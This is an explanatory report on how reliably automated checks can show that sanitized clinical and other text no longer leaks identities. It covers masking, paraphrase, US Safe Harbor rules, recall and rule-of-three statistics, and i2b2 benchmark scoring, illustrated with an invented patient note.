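# How reliably can automated checks show that sanitized text no longer leaks what it was meant to hide?

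## How text is sanitized and what a check should show

Text sanitization means changing a document so that it no longer reveals chosen information, usually the identity of someone it describes. Hospitals sanitize clinical notes before outside researchers read them, which is called de-identification, and courts sanitize judgments before publication. People used to do this by hand. Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, reported that resident clinicians got through about 18,000 words an hour and that a single human reader catches 81% of identifiers. Software now does much of the removal, and often the checking too. A checking program processes the sanitized text and either returns a score or labels the text clean.

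How far such a verdict can be trusted depends on what the program measured. An invented clinic note illustrates the differences. In it, MRN stands for the patient's medical record number.

> Ruth Halvorsen, 52, MRN 4471902, seen 14 March 2024. Principal of the elementary school in Dunmore Falls. Wilson's disease since 2019, on trientine. Fell from the stage at the school's centenary concert and broke her left wrist. Husband Carl says the tremor is worse at night. Mrs Halvorsen asks about returning to work.

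### One note, sanitized five ways

Masking puts a black bar or a placeholder over each identifier. Suppose ordinary software does it, with ordinary mistakes:

> [PERSON], 52, MRN [ID], seen [DATE]. Principal of the elementary school in [TOWN]. [PERSON]'s disease since [DATE], on trientine. Fell from the stage at the school's centenary concert and broke her left wrist. Husband Carl says the tremor is worse at night. Mrs [PERSON] asks about returning to work.

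The software missed the name "Carl". It also mistook the "Wilson" in "Wilson's disease" for a surname and removed the year of diagnosis, which US rules allow it to keep. A physician can infer the disease from the drug, since doctors prescribe trientine for Wilson's disease and very little else. The text still mentions the concert, so anyone who finds a local news item about a principal who fell off the stage at her school's centenary can learn the patient's name despite the placeholders.

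Surrogate replacement starts from the same detections but fills the gaps with realistic fakes:

> Joan Pettersen, 52, MRN 8830146, seen 2 April 2024. Principal of the elementary school in Corliss. Pruitt's disease since 2017, on trientine. Fell from the stage at the school's centenary concert and broke her left wrist. Husband Carl says the tremor is worse at night. Mrs Pettersen asks about returning to work.

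The name Carl stood out among placeholders, but here it looks like another invention, which is the method's appeal. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) describe the method, usually called Hidden in Plain Sight, in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. They say a reader cannot tell the leaked value from the fake ones, a claim that experimenters have tested on human readers. The job, the drug and the accident can still be read as easily as before. The note also now contains a disease that does not exist, and nothing warns the researcher about it.

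Generalisation keeps each statement true and makes it vaguer:

> A woman in her fifties who works in education was seen in 2024. She has had a rare metabolic disorder for some years and is on medication. She fell at a public event and broke a wrist. A relative says one symptom is worse at night. She asks about returning to work.

A stranger would struggle to identify her from this text, but a teacher who was at the concert could easily do so and would learn that she has a rare metabolic disorder. The text also no longer names trientine, which anyone studying the drug would need.

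A language model with instructions to paraphrase the note and leave out identifying details might produce:

> A school principal in her early fifties, who takes trientine for Wilson's disease, came in after falling off the stage at her school's hundredth anniversary celebration. She fractured her left wrist. Her husband has noticed more shaking at night, and she wants to know when she can return to work.

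The paraphrase removes the names, number, date and town, as well as "Carl", and shares no run of four words with the original. But it restores the mention of the disease, which the masking software had removed by accident, and keeps all the details someone would need for a web search.

Synthetic regeneration gives up on Ruth Halvorsen altogether. A model that has learned from many notes writes a new one about nobody in particular:

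> Man, 47, restaurant manager. Wilson's disease, on trientine. Slipped on ice and fractured his right ankle. Partner reports poor sleep.

If the generator worked as intended, its synthetic text reveals nothing about the real patient. If it had only a handful of Wilson's disease notes to learn from, it may well copy her fall off a stage into the next note it invents. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg et al., 2025) cites work on clinical notes in which synthetic text as useful as real data carried similar privacy risks.

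### Identifiers, and two routes through US law

Ruth Halvorsen's name and record number are direct identifiers, because each is enough to identify her. Her age, town, job and disease are quasi-identifiers, which identify her only when combined with each other or with something a reader already knows. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, gender and the first three digits of a ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full date of birth, gender and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half. Quasi-identifiers can't all be listed in advance. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) treats their possible types as unbounded, with examples ranging from nationality to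 the number of someone's criminal convictions.

Protected health information (PHI) is the US legal term for health information that identifies a patient or reasonably could. A name is PHI when it appears on a clinic's appointment list, but not when it appears in a phone book. De-identification benchmarks use the term more narrowly, to mean the identifying words a system should remove.

US rules offer a hospital two ways to establish that a record is no longer PHI. One of them, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove the 18 kinds of identifier listed in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. They include names, places smaller than a state, dates more exact than a year, ages over 89, various contact details and serial numbers, and any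 other unique number, characteristic or code. In the invented note, the hospital must remove the three mentions of a name, the record number, the day and month, and the town, but it can keep the age of 52, the year 2019, the drug and the disease.

Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient, a condition people tend to forget. In an HHS example similar to the concert, a patient gives birth to an unusually large number of children at once. If the hospital knows the press covered the birth, deleting the listed identifiers is not enough. So a correctly masked version of the Halvorsen note fails Safe Harbor if the hospital saw the newspaper story, but the same text may well pass if it did not. A program cannot determine this from the text alone. HHS also allows some ambiguous details to remain. "Newark, NJ" can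 stay in intake notes because it could be either the patient's home or the site of a car accident, but a benchmark that marks every town for removal would count it as a miss.

Under the alternative, Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical training must determine and document that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient from the record, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no number for "very small" and acknowledges that some risk remains under either method. Because computing power and public data change, some experts put a time limit on their findings.

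European law is closer to the expert's approach than to the list. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation (EDPB, 2026) treat data as anonymous when it meets three criteria, and call for further analysis when it fails any of them. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the criteria are that nobody can isolate one individual's record, join records to outside information in a way that identifies someone, or deduce enough about a person to single them out.

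### Four questions inside the word "clean"

People who call a sanitized text clean may have any of these in mind:

- Detection: did the sanitizer find every listed item?
- Survival: does any listed item remain in the output?
- Inference: can a reader work out the hidden fact anyway?
- Linkage: can someone connect the text to a particular person?

Detection has the best-established measures, recall and precision. The Halvorsen note contains six mentions of Safe Harbor identifiers: the patient's full name, the record number, the date of the visit, the town, Carl, and the surname again in the last sentence. The masking software found five of them, so its recall, the share of identifier mentions it found, is 5/6, or 83%. It also wrongly flagged Wilson and 2019, so its precision, the share of its flags that were right, is 5/7, or 71%. Low recall is the more serious problem because missed identifiers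 expose patients, whereas wrong flags only damage the text.

Even this simple count involves choices. If the software had caught "Carl" and missed "Mrs Halvorsen", recall would still be 83%, but the patient's surname would remain in the last line. Pilán and colleagues therefore give credit for an identifier only if the sanitizer masks every occurrence of it in the document. Ford and colleagues point to another choice, between counting missed identifiers and counting documents with at least one miss, and this note fails by the document count.

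Masking removes what a detector flags and leaves what it misses, so checking detection is nearly the same as checking what survives. This is not true of rewriting. A paraphrase can drop Carl even though no detector flagged him. It can also turn a correctly flagged "Mrs Halvorsen" into "Mrs H.", and HHS states explicitly that initials, like the last four digits of a Social Security number, do not satisfy Safe Harbor.

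Someone can infer hidden information from a text even if no identifier survives in it. The inference from trientine to Wilson's disease is one example. Pilán and colleagues give another from court records. If every case involving people of one nationality ended in the same verdict, anyone who knows that a person of that nationality is in the collection also knows that person's verdict, without finding their file. Privacy researchers call this attribute disclosure, to distinguish it from identity disclosure, in which someone links a document to a name.

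According to HHS, linkage requires a distinctive record, another source that attaches names to the same details, and a way to match the two. The concert provides all three. Once a match succeeds, everything else in the note can be tied to Ruth Halvorsen, including details the sanitizer left in because they looked harmless.

### Which checks bear on which questions

| Check | How it works | Question it bears on | Likely result on the paraphrased note |
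|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanner | Matches text against dictionaries and fixed formats | Detection and survival, for items that fit its patterns | No hits, or a false alarm on "Wilson" |
| Entity recogniser | Labels names, places and dates using context | Detection and survival, for the categories in its training | Much the same |
| Word-overlap score | Counts words and phrases shared with the original | None of the four directly | Low overlap, easily mistaken for privacy |
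| LLM judge | A language model gives a verdict on whether the text reveals something | Survival and inference, for whatever the prompt names | Depends on the prompt |
| Simulated attack | An adversary guesses the hidden values, and a scorer compares them with the truth | Inference; linkage if the adversary has outside information | Disease, job and sex recovered; name too, given a news search |

The scanner that Neamatullah and colleagues built is an example of the pattern approach. It combines lists of known patients and staff, general lists of names and places, cue words such as "Dr." or "Hospital" that often appear next to identifiers, and a dictionary of ordinary words to reduce false alarms. It found an estimated 94% of identifiers in nursing notes not used in its development, which its developers thought was probably still too low for public release. Pattern-based scanners can miss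 identifiers written in ways their developers did not foresee. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples, a date written 12.20.2001 and "Cal" for California. Machine-learned recognisers handle unfamiliar names better, but training them requires a large body of text in which people have already marked the identifiers.

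Neither tool is designed to detect the concert. Even near-perfect detection of direct identifiers can leave text poorly protected against inference. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an entity recogniser over 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but a language model could still infer about two-thirds of the personal facts about the people involved. The score gives a recovered sex the same weight as a recovered name, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of those people were identifiable.

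Word overlap with the original deserves particular suspicion as a check for leaks, because it is easy to compute and looks relevant. The paraphrase of the Halvorsen note would score low on overlap, yet it leaks nearly everything. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one overlap score, BLEU, to measure how well an anonymiser preserves the harmless parts of the text, so a high score there is a good result.

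When a language model does the checking, the result depends heavily on which attributes the prompt names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a loop in which one step infers a chosen set of attributes from the text and the next rewrites it, until the model can infer none of them or the loop reaches its round limit. The result covers only those attributes. Krčo and colleagues tested an earlier method of the same kind on texts that plainly stated the attributes at stake. It left 2% of people re-identifiable when it was given those exact attributes and 56% when it was given a generic list.

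The benchmark by Krčo and colleagues is also a good example of a simulated attack. They generated texts about fictional people whose traits follow US census data, so they knew the right answers, and had a language model guess those traits from the anonymised versions. If the model recovers any direct identifier, the risk for that person is 1. Otherwise, the risk is the estimated probability that the recovered quasi-identifiers pick out the right individual in the US population. Anything above 0.2 counts as re-identification, which corresponds to a group of fewer than five people. This improves on recall, which treats a missed gender and a missed date of birth as equal errors. However, the attacker only calculates this probability and never searches for anyone, and the calculation leaves out details that are not census variables, such as a centenary concert.

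### Rewriting defences

A rewriting defence applies these methods to an AI model's output, redacting, paraphrasing or regenerating the text before anyone else receives it. For example, an assistant with access to patient files might draft a reply to an insurer, and a second model might rewrite the draft before it is sent. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) examines a similar setup, in which a locally run model replaces sensitive details before the text reaches another model that answers questions about it. It measures privacy by recall, which covers detection but not inference or linkage.

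The makers of such a defence need answers to all four questions, but which matters most depends on the secret. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) distinguishes anonymisation, which protects personal identity, from sanitization, which covers sensitive content more broadly. If the secret is a password, the main question is whether it survives in the text, because nobody can infer a random string from its surroundings. A diagnosis or an unannounced merger can still be obvious from the remaining text after a rewrite removes every mention of it.

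Linkage is harder to control for a system that answers repeatedly than for a hospital that releases a file once. HHS warns that two data sets, one with exact locations and rough ages and the other with rough locations and exact ages, can each be acceptable alone but dangerous if someone can merge them. A model that rewrites the same patient's file twice can accidentally create the same problem by blurring the town in one reply and the job in the other, and a check that examines each reply separately will pass both.

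## What a clean result can prove in theory

The easiest case is a hospital that has fixed its list of identifiers and only wants to know whether any remain in the text it releases. The hospital can answer that question statistically, but the result is usually less reassuring than the recall score.

### From missed identifiers to leaking documents

If software finds each identifier with probability $r$, and its misses are independent, it finds all $k$ identifiers in a document with probability $r^k$. The chance that at least one residual identifier remains is therefore

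$$1 - r^k$$

With 99% recall and eight identifiers per document, $0.99^8$ is about 0.923, so 7.7% of documents still contain at least one identifier. Documents with more identifiers leak more often. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for software that replaces sensitive values before text goes to an outside model, uses test documents with about 30 such values each in Russian and 26 in English. At 99% recall, the same formula gives leaks in 26% of the Russian documents and 23% of the English ones. The software would need about 99.87% recall to reduce the leak rate to 1% for documents with eight identifiers.

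On real records, the share of identifiers a tool catches can be far higher than the share of documents in which it catches them all. In *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016) ran a rule-based tool on a standard set of annotated clinical records. The tool caught 80% of the direct identifiers, but it caught all of them in only 19% of the documents.

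Misses are rarely independent, though. A tool that fails on an unusual surname will probably fail on it each time it appears. When misses cluster, fewer documents leak, but each of those exposes more. With average recall of 99% and eight identifiers per document, 1% of documents would leak if the tool missed either everything in a document or nothing, and 8% would leak if it never missed two in the same document. The 7.7% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the highest share of leaking documents possible at that level of recall. Scaiano and colleagues found moderate clustering in their data. A formula that assumed independence predicted that 47% of documents would leak two or more quasi-identifiers, but only 37% did.

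But clustering can also concentrate the risk on particular patients. Suppose the tool has 100% recall on nine notes in ten and 90% on the rest, perhaps because those patients' names come from a language missing from its training data. Average recall is still 99%, and 5.7% of all notes leak, but the leak rate in the weaker group is 57%.

Clustering also makes test results less certain, since a thousand identifiers from 40 notes are much weaker evidence than a thousand identifiers from a thousand notes. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which evaluates de-identification software for clinical notes, allows for this by resampling whole documents when it computes confidence intervals.

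### No leaks in 300 documents

Measuring recall requires an answer key, and nobody has one for text that is about to be released. A hospital can instead check a random sample of sanitized documents for leaks. If it finds none, how high could the leak rate still be?

If a share $p$ of all documents leak, then $n$ independently drawn documents are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

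$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. For 300 clean documents, the bound is 1%. If the hospital then releases 100,000 documents, 1,000 of them could contain leaks, and a sample of 300 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing none.

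That 5% measures how often such samples mislead. It does not mean the true leak rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. That probability depends on what one believed before looking. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including those earlier beliefs openly in the calculation, partly because supposedly neutral starting points give conflicting answers. For 300 clean documents, treating all leak rates as equally likely beforehand gives a 95% upper limit of about 1%, while another standard neutral choice, Jeffreys's prior, gives about 0.64%.

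The rule so far assumes a checker that never misses a leak. If it catches only a share $s$ of leaking documents and raises no false alarms, it flags a random document with probability $ps$. The same derivation then gives an upper bound of

$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

Epidemiologists use this reasoning to argue that a population is free of a disease. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* includes the diagnostic test's sensitivity in the binomial formula. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every individual.

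| Clean documents | Checker catches all leaks | Catches half | Catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

To support a leak rate below 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 clean documents with a perfect checker, or 60,000 with one that catches half of leaks. Smaller samples are weak evidence about rare leaks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through a similar problem for safety tests of AI models. A run of 520 trials with no harmful output is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it does little to distinguish the two rates.

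Adding separate bounds for each type of identifier exaggerates the risk. If 300 documents contain no leaks of any of ten types of identifier, such as names and dates, the rule of three gives a bound of 1% for each type, and adding these bounds suggests that up to 10% of documents may leak. But the rule also applies directly to leaks of any type, and since the sample contains none, the overall bound is 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism in this way.

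### When nobody knows how good the checker is

The bound $3/(ns)$ is useful only if $s$ is known. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality gate on an AI agent that takes food orders. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so $s$ was effectively zero for most of those defects and the formula gives no bound for them.

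Correcting the flagged rate for missed leaks does not make a clean result more informative. If a checker that catches half of all leaks flags 2% of documents, the natural estimate is that 4% leak, a simple case of the Rogan–Gladen correction. But if it flags nothing, the corrected estimate is zero whatever share of leaks the checker catches, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true rate cannot be recovered from the checker's output.

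A tester can estimate $s$ by planting leaks and counting how many the checker finds, but that estimate is uncertain. If the checker finds 10 of 20 planted leaks, the 95% interval for $s$ runs from about 27% to 73%, so the bound from 300 clean documents could be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.7%. The planted leaks also need to resemble the ones sanitizers leave behind, because a checker that finds every planted "John Smith" may still miss "Mrs H."

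Some checkers test only the items that the sanitizer itself flagged, asking for each one whether a reader could still recover it. By design they are blind to everything the sanitizer missed. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) proves a bound for this case. When the sanitizer has no false flags, it reduces to

$$\text{true leakage} \le r \times \text{measured leakage} + (1 - r)$$

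If a checker has 90% recall and measures 2% leakage, true leakage could be as high as 11.8%. Ten percentage points of that would come from items the checker never examined.

### Adding a second check

How much a second program helps when run over the output of the first depends on whether the two miss the same identifiers. Suppose one check misses 5% of identifiers and the other misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same identifier 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time. If the second misses everything the first one misses, the joint miss rate stays at 5% and the second check adds nothing. For documents with eight identifiers, if misses are independent from one identifier to the next, 3.9% of documents leak in the first case and 34% in the second.

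The two separate scores are not enough to tell which of these is true. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) makes the same point about AI safeguards in general. Two safeguards with failure rates of 10% and 20% can fail together anywhere from never to 10% of the time. These limits go back to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

The hospital needs the second check's miss rate on the identifiers the first check missed. That rate may well be much higher than its overall miss rate, because the first check has already removed the easy ones. If the second check catches 90% of all identifiers but only 20% of those the first check missed, the joint miss rate is 4%. Combining methods that fail for different reasons helps. Two recognisers trained on the same hospital records may both miss "Carl" in the Halvorsen note, while a plain lookup in the hospital's next-of-kin list would find it, even if the lookup scores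 worse overall. In *Morpheus* (2026), the second layer of the Greek clinical system failed to catch what the first layer had missed.

### Can anyone list what is private?

This arithmetic needs an agreed definition of a leak. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that no list of items can define a leak in free text. They were writing about language model training data, but their argument does not depend on that use. They doubt that anyone can specify the private information in advance, that software can recognise it, and that software can then remove it, all of which sanitization assumes.

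In one example, Alice texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Deleting her messages leaves Bob's reply, which asks about custody of her children, and a later message in which Bob tells Charlie about the divorce. Anyone who understands why people fight over custody could infer the divorce from the reply alone.

Whether a message violates Alice's privacy also depends on who reads it. Brown and colleagues draw on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which people's expectations depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it was shared. Bob may read a sentence about the divorce that Alice's employer may not. These circumstances often don't appear in the text, so even a human reader could not judge it correctly. They can also change after the redaction, so a text that was harmless on release can later become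 sensitive.

One part of this argument is out of date. In 2022, Brown and colleagues thought current algorithms could not infer a divorce from a mention of custody. Language models now make such inferences easily, as the experiment on masked European court judgments showed. The part about missing context has held up better, because no model, however capable, can determine from the Halvorsen note alone whether its next reader attended the concert.

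Brown and colleagues accept sanitization as a way to remove well-defined items that are sensitive in any context, such as a card number in the usual format. They object to the further claim that the remaining text preserves privacy.

### Bounded risk against a stated attacker

People who manage data releases usually make a narrower claim, that a particular kind of attacker is unlikely to succeed. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, write the risk as

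$$R = P(A) \times P(D \mid A)$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that an attack happens and $P(D \mid A)$ the probability that it succeeds if it does. Sanitization lowers the second term. Locked-down computers, contracts and staff training lower the first. For clinical text, Ford and colleagues multiply the chance that an identifier leaks by the chance that someone recognises the leak and the chance that an attacker gains access. With invented figures of 7.7%, 10% and 1%, the product is about 1 in 13,000, which many hospitals would accept even though the software on its own leaves a residual identifier in one note in thirteen.

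The calculation can also give the recall a tool needs to meet an acceptable level of risk. d'Entremont and colleagues did this for search queries that Alphabet, which funded their study, has to share with rival search engines under EU law. For an acceptable risk of 5%, they calculated a required recall of 0.95 if nothing else protects the data and 0.88 if access controls also protect it. A further adjustment for data errors and the need to verify matches raised the figure to 0.976, so the required recall varied by almost ten percentage points for the same text and software.

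This is a reasonable answer to Brown and colleagues as long as the attacker in the calculation resembles the people who will try to identify patients in the data. The intruders in the search study worked from public sources, and their ethics approval barred them from looking for people they knew. Yet in an earlier test on UK census outputs, which d'Entremont and colleagues also describe, 59 of the 81 identification claims concerned the intruders' own family and friends. The search study therefore did not test attackers like the teacher at the Dunmore Falls concert, who knew the patient. A risk that is negligible for the average patient may also be large for one whose fall from a stage was seen by the whole school.

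### Three formal definitions

Mathematicians have tried to replace such judgments with properties that someone can prove. The simplest is k-anonymity, which applies to tables. If $q_i$ stands for the quasi-identifier values in record $i$, a table is k-anonymous when

$$|\{j : q_j = q_i\}| \ge k \quad \text{for every record } i$$

Here $k$ is the minimum group size, so each record must share its values with at least $k - 1$ others. Someone who knows only those values about a person then has at most a 1 in $k$ chance of picking the right record. Scaiano and colleagues report that data custodians have traditionally used groups of five, and larger groups for some public releases. The guarantee does not cover attribute disclosure, since all five people in Ruth Halvorsen's group might have Wilson's disease.

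Free text has no fixed columns and no complete list of quasi-identifiers to put into $q_i$. Few other patients will match Ruth Halvorsen on her drug, job and fall, and the sanitizer would have to make the note so vague that little information remained before four others matched. According to d'Entremont and colleagues, the European Commission rejected calls to apply k-anonymity jointly to the query text and metadata in Alphabet's search data because it wanted to keep the data useful.

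Information theory measures how much a released text $T$ reduces uncertainty about a secret $S$:

$$I(S;T) = H(S) - H(S \mid T)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a patient is equally likely to live in any of eight towns, $H(S)$ is 3 bits. A note that narrows the choice to two towns leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it leaks 2 bits. When $I(S;T)$ is zero, the text is statistically independent of the secret, and reading it doesn't help anyone guess the secret. A small positive value is a much weaker guarantee, because $I(S;T)$ is an average. If one note in a thousand reveals the town and the rest reveal nothing, the average leakage is 0.003 bits.

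Computing the formula also requires the probability of every secret given every possible text, which nobody knows for ordinary language. Software has to estimate these probabilities, and the estimates strongly affect the result. *Toward sensitive document release with privacy guarantees* (2017) proposes a formal model in which the user names a sensitive topic and the software removes the terms that disclose it. On a document about HIV, under one version of the model, recall ranged from 33% to 100% depending on how the software estimated probabilities and whether it considered terms singly or in groups. In the settings that reached 100%, over 40% of the removals were unnecessary.

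Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a program releases. A randomised program $A$ satisfies it, with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in O]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including someone's record can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is a factor of nearly 3,000, so calling a method differentially private means little without giving $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is attractive because it holds whatever the attacker already knows, but it is a property of the program, so no check can establish it by reading a finished text.

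The difficulty with text is deciding what counts as a record. If each word is a record, the guarantee covers a change to only one word, so a diagnosis that can be inferred from the drug, the symptoms and the specialist's name gets much weaker protection. If the whole note is the record and $\varepsilon$ is small, the program must be almost equally likely to produce a given output from Ruth Halvorsen's note as from a stranger's, so it can't paraphrase her note faithfully.

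For collections of messages, Brown and colleagues consider treating everything one person wrote as a single record. This protects a private search history well, but it fails to protect Alice, whose divorce also appears in Bob's messages. The guarantee extends to groups, with $\varepsilon$ multiplied by the number of people. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a secret that appears in ten people's messages has a limit of $e^5$, or about 148, although a secret shared among ten friends may be no less sensitive than one kept by a single person.

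### What a failed attack shows

Without a formal guarantee, testers attack the text themselves and count what they recover. Any correct answers beyond what they could have guessed without the text are leakage. A better-equipped attacker might recover more, so the test gives only a lower bound on what the text leaks. If an attack recovers nothing, that lower bound is zero, which was already known before the test.

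d'Entremont and colleagues describe a case where the bound moved. In a test commissioned by the UK's Office for National Statistics, researchers tried to match 50 people to their records in a labour survey. With free public information they correctly matched six, or 12%. After they bought commercial data, at a cost of about £13 per person, they matched twelve. In a second survey, a code for small geographic areas raised the number of correct one-to-one matches from one to fourteen. The surveys were the same throughout, and only the attackers' auxiliary information had improved. Attack methods improve as well, while a published text stays as it was on the day of release.

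A failed attack can count as evidence of safety if the attack would probably have worked on leaky text. Kaur quantifies this for tests of AI models. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptably safe one, a single failure shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure carries no information, however many times the tester repeats it. To learn something about how often an attack succeeds on leaky text, a tester can run it on documents with known secrets left in. If it cannot recover those secrets, its failure on the real release is not evidence of safety.

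## Scores on annotated benchmarks since 2006

Testing a sanitizer on known secrets requires documents in which someone has found all the secrets. For clinical notes, annotators read each record and mark every piece of PHI. The organisers then usually replace the real values with surrogates, because privacy law would otherwise prevent them from sharing the records with outside teams. The records and the annotators' marks together form a benchmark, and a program's score measures how closely its marks match the annotators'.

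### Scoring a single name

Suppose the annotators marked "Ruth Halvorsen" in the invented clinic note and a program marked only "Ruth". The released note would begin "[PERSON] Halvorsen, 52". Another program might mark too much, "Ruth Halvorsen, 52", and hide the age along with the name. Four common rules score these results very differently.

| Rule | What counts as found | Program marks "Ruth" | Program marks "Ruth Halvorsen, 52" |
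|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Each word separately | 1 word of 2 | 2 words of 2 |
| Exact span | Same start and end as the annotators' mark | Miss | Miss |
| Partial match | Any overlap with the annotators' mark | Success | Success |
| Full containment | At least everything the annotators marked | Miss | Success |

Partial matching gives a program full credit for hiding part of a name, even if the surname stays visible. Exact matching counts it as an error when a program hides the whole name along with a neighboring word. Full containment, which requires only that the whole name be hidden, is the best guide to leaks, as long as evaluators also count the harmless text that the program removes.

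The choice of matching rule can greatly change a tool's score. Ferrández, South and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran’s health administration clinical documents*, tested five tools on 225 notes and counted an overlap of even one character as a partial match. A tool called MeDS found 99% of the 206 patient names by that rule, but only 69% by full containment. It therefore marked only part of the name in about 60 cases.

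Many benchmarks also require the right label, so a program that hides a doctor's name but labels it as a patient's gets no credit, even though nothing leaks. Strict scoring can therefore understate how well a tool protects people, while partial credit can overstate it.

Organisers usually rank tools by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The masked Halvorsen note has a precision of 5/7 and a recall of 5/6, which gives an F1 of 0.77. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits, 2007) acknowledged that recall generally matters more than precision in this field, but weighted the two equally because nobody had established how much more.

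Tools with the same F1 score can differ widely in how often they leave identifiers in a document. A tool with 98% recall and 85% precision has an F1 of 0.91, and so does a tool with 85% recall and 98% precision. If misses are independent and every document has eight identifiers, the high-recall tool leaves at least one identifier in 15% of documents and the high-precision tool in 73%.

### Invented names in the 2006 challenge

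Uzuner and colleagues ran the first shared test of clinical de-identification in 2006 for i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a US research project. They used 889 discharge summaries from Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Massachusetts. A program first marked the identifying details, then three annotators corrected each record in turn and settled disagreements by discussion. Seven teams trained their systems on 669 of the records and ran them on the other 220. The best systems had F-measures above 98%.

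To stop programs from relying on lists of known names, the organisers created the names in those records by shuffling the syllables of real ones, which produced a person called "Girresnet, Diedreo A." and a "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial Hospital". The share of patient names containing a word missing from dictionaries rose from 34% in the original records to 80% in the challenge version. The organisers also named some patients and doctors after diseases, treatments and medical tests, to see whether programs could tell names from medical terms.

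This made the test harder than real notes in some respects. The systems did well on the nonsense names but poorly on the ones that were also medical terms. However, a program can learn that a capitalised nonsense word is probably a name, and that clue is missing for a real name like "Carl". Place names also became easier, because the shuffling reduced the share containing a word that also appeared as ordinary text in the collection from 44% to 20%.

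A simpler reason to be careful with the 98% is that most identifiers in discharge summaries are dates, record numbers and doctors' names. Patient names made up only 402 of the 7,749 identifying words in the test records, so a program could have missed every patient name and still had a word-level recall of 94.8%.

### Longer records in 2014, psychiatric records in 2016

The next challenge, in 2014, was the i2b2/UTHealth task, which used 1,304 records from 296 diabetic patients. Each patient had several records written over time, which makes patients easier to identify. The organisers also asked for details beyond the legal list of identifiers, including professions, hospitals and all ages.

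*A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018) reports that the winning system, from a field of ten teams, had an F1 of 0.936, or 0.957 when only the categories in US law counted. The system scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on dates, ages, contact details and names, but 0.69 on professions, where such a system misses phrases like "principal of the elementary school". About 70% of its 1,161 errors were identifiers it failed to mark at all.

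Some disagreement with the answer key is unavoidable, because human annotators disagree with it too. The individual annotators for the 2014 records averaged a word-level F1 of 0.927 against the final version produced by arbitration and proofreading.

Neural networks then pushed scores higher, though it is hard to say by how much. Chomutare, in *Clinical Notes De-Identification*, lists an F1 of 0.987 from 2019 and 0.959 from 2020. The 2019 researchers only checked, word by word, whether the program had flagged PHI, while the 2020 researchers used strict matching of whole identifiers, so the lower score doesn't mean that programs had become worse.

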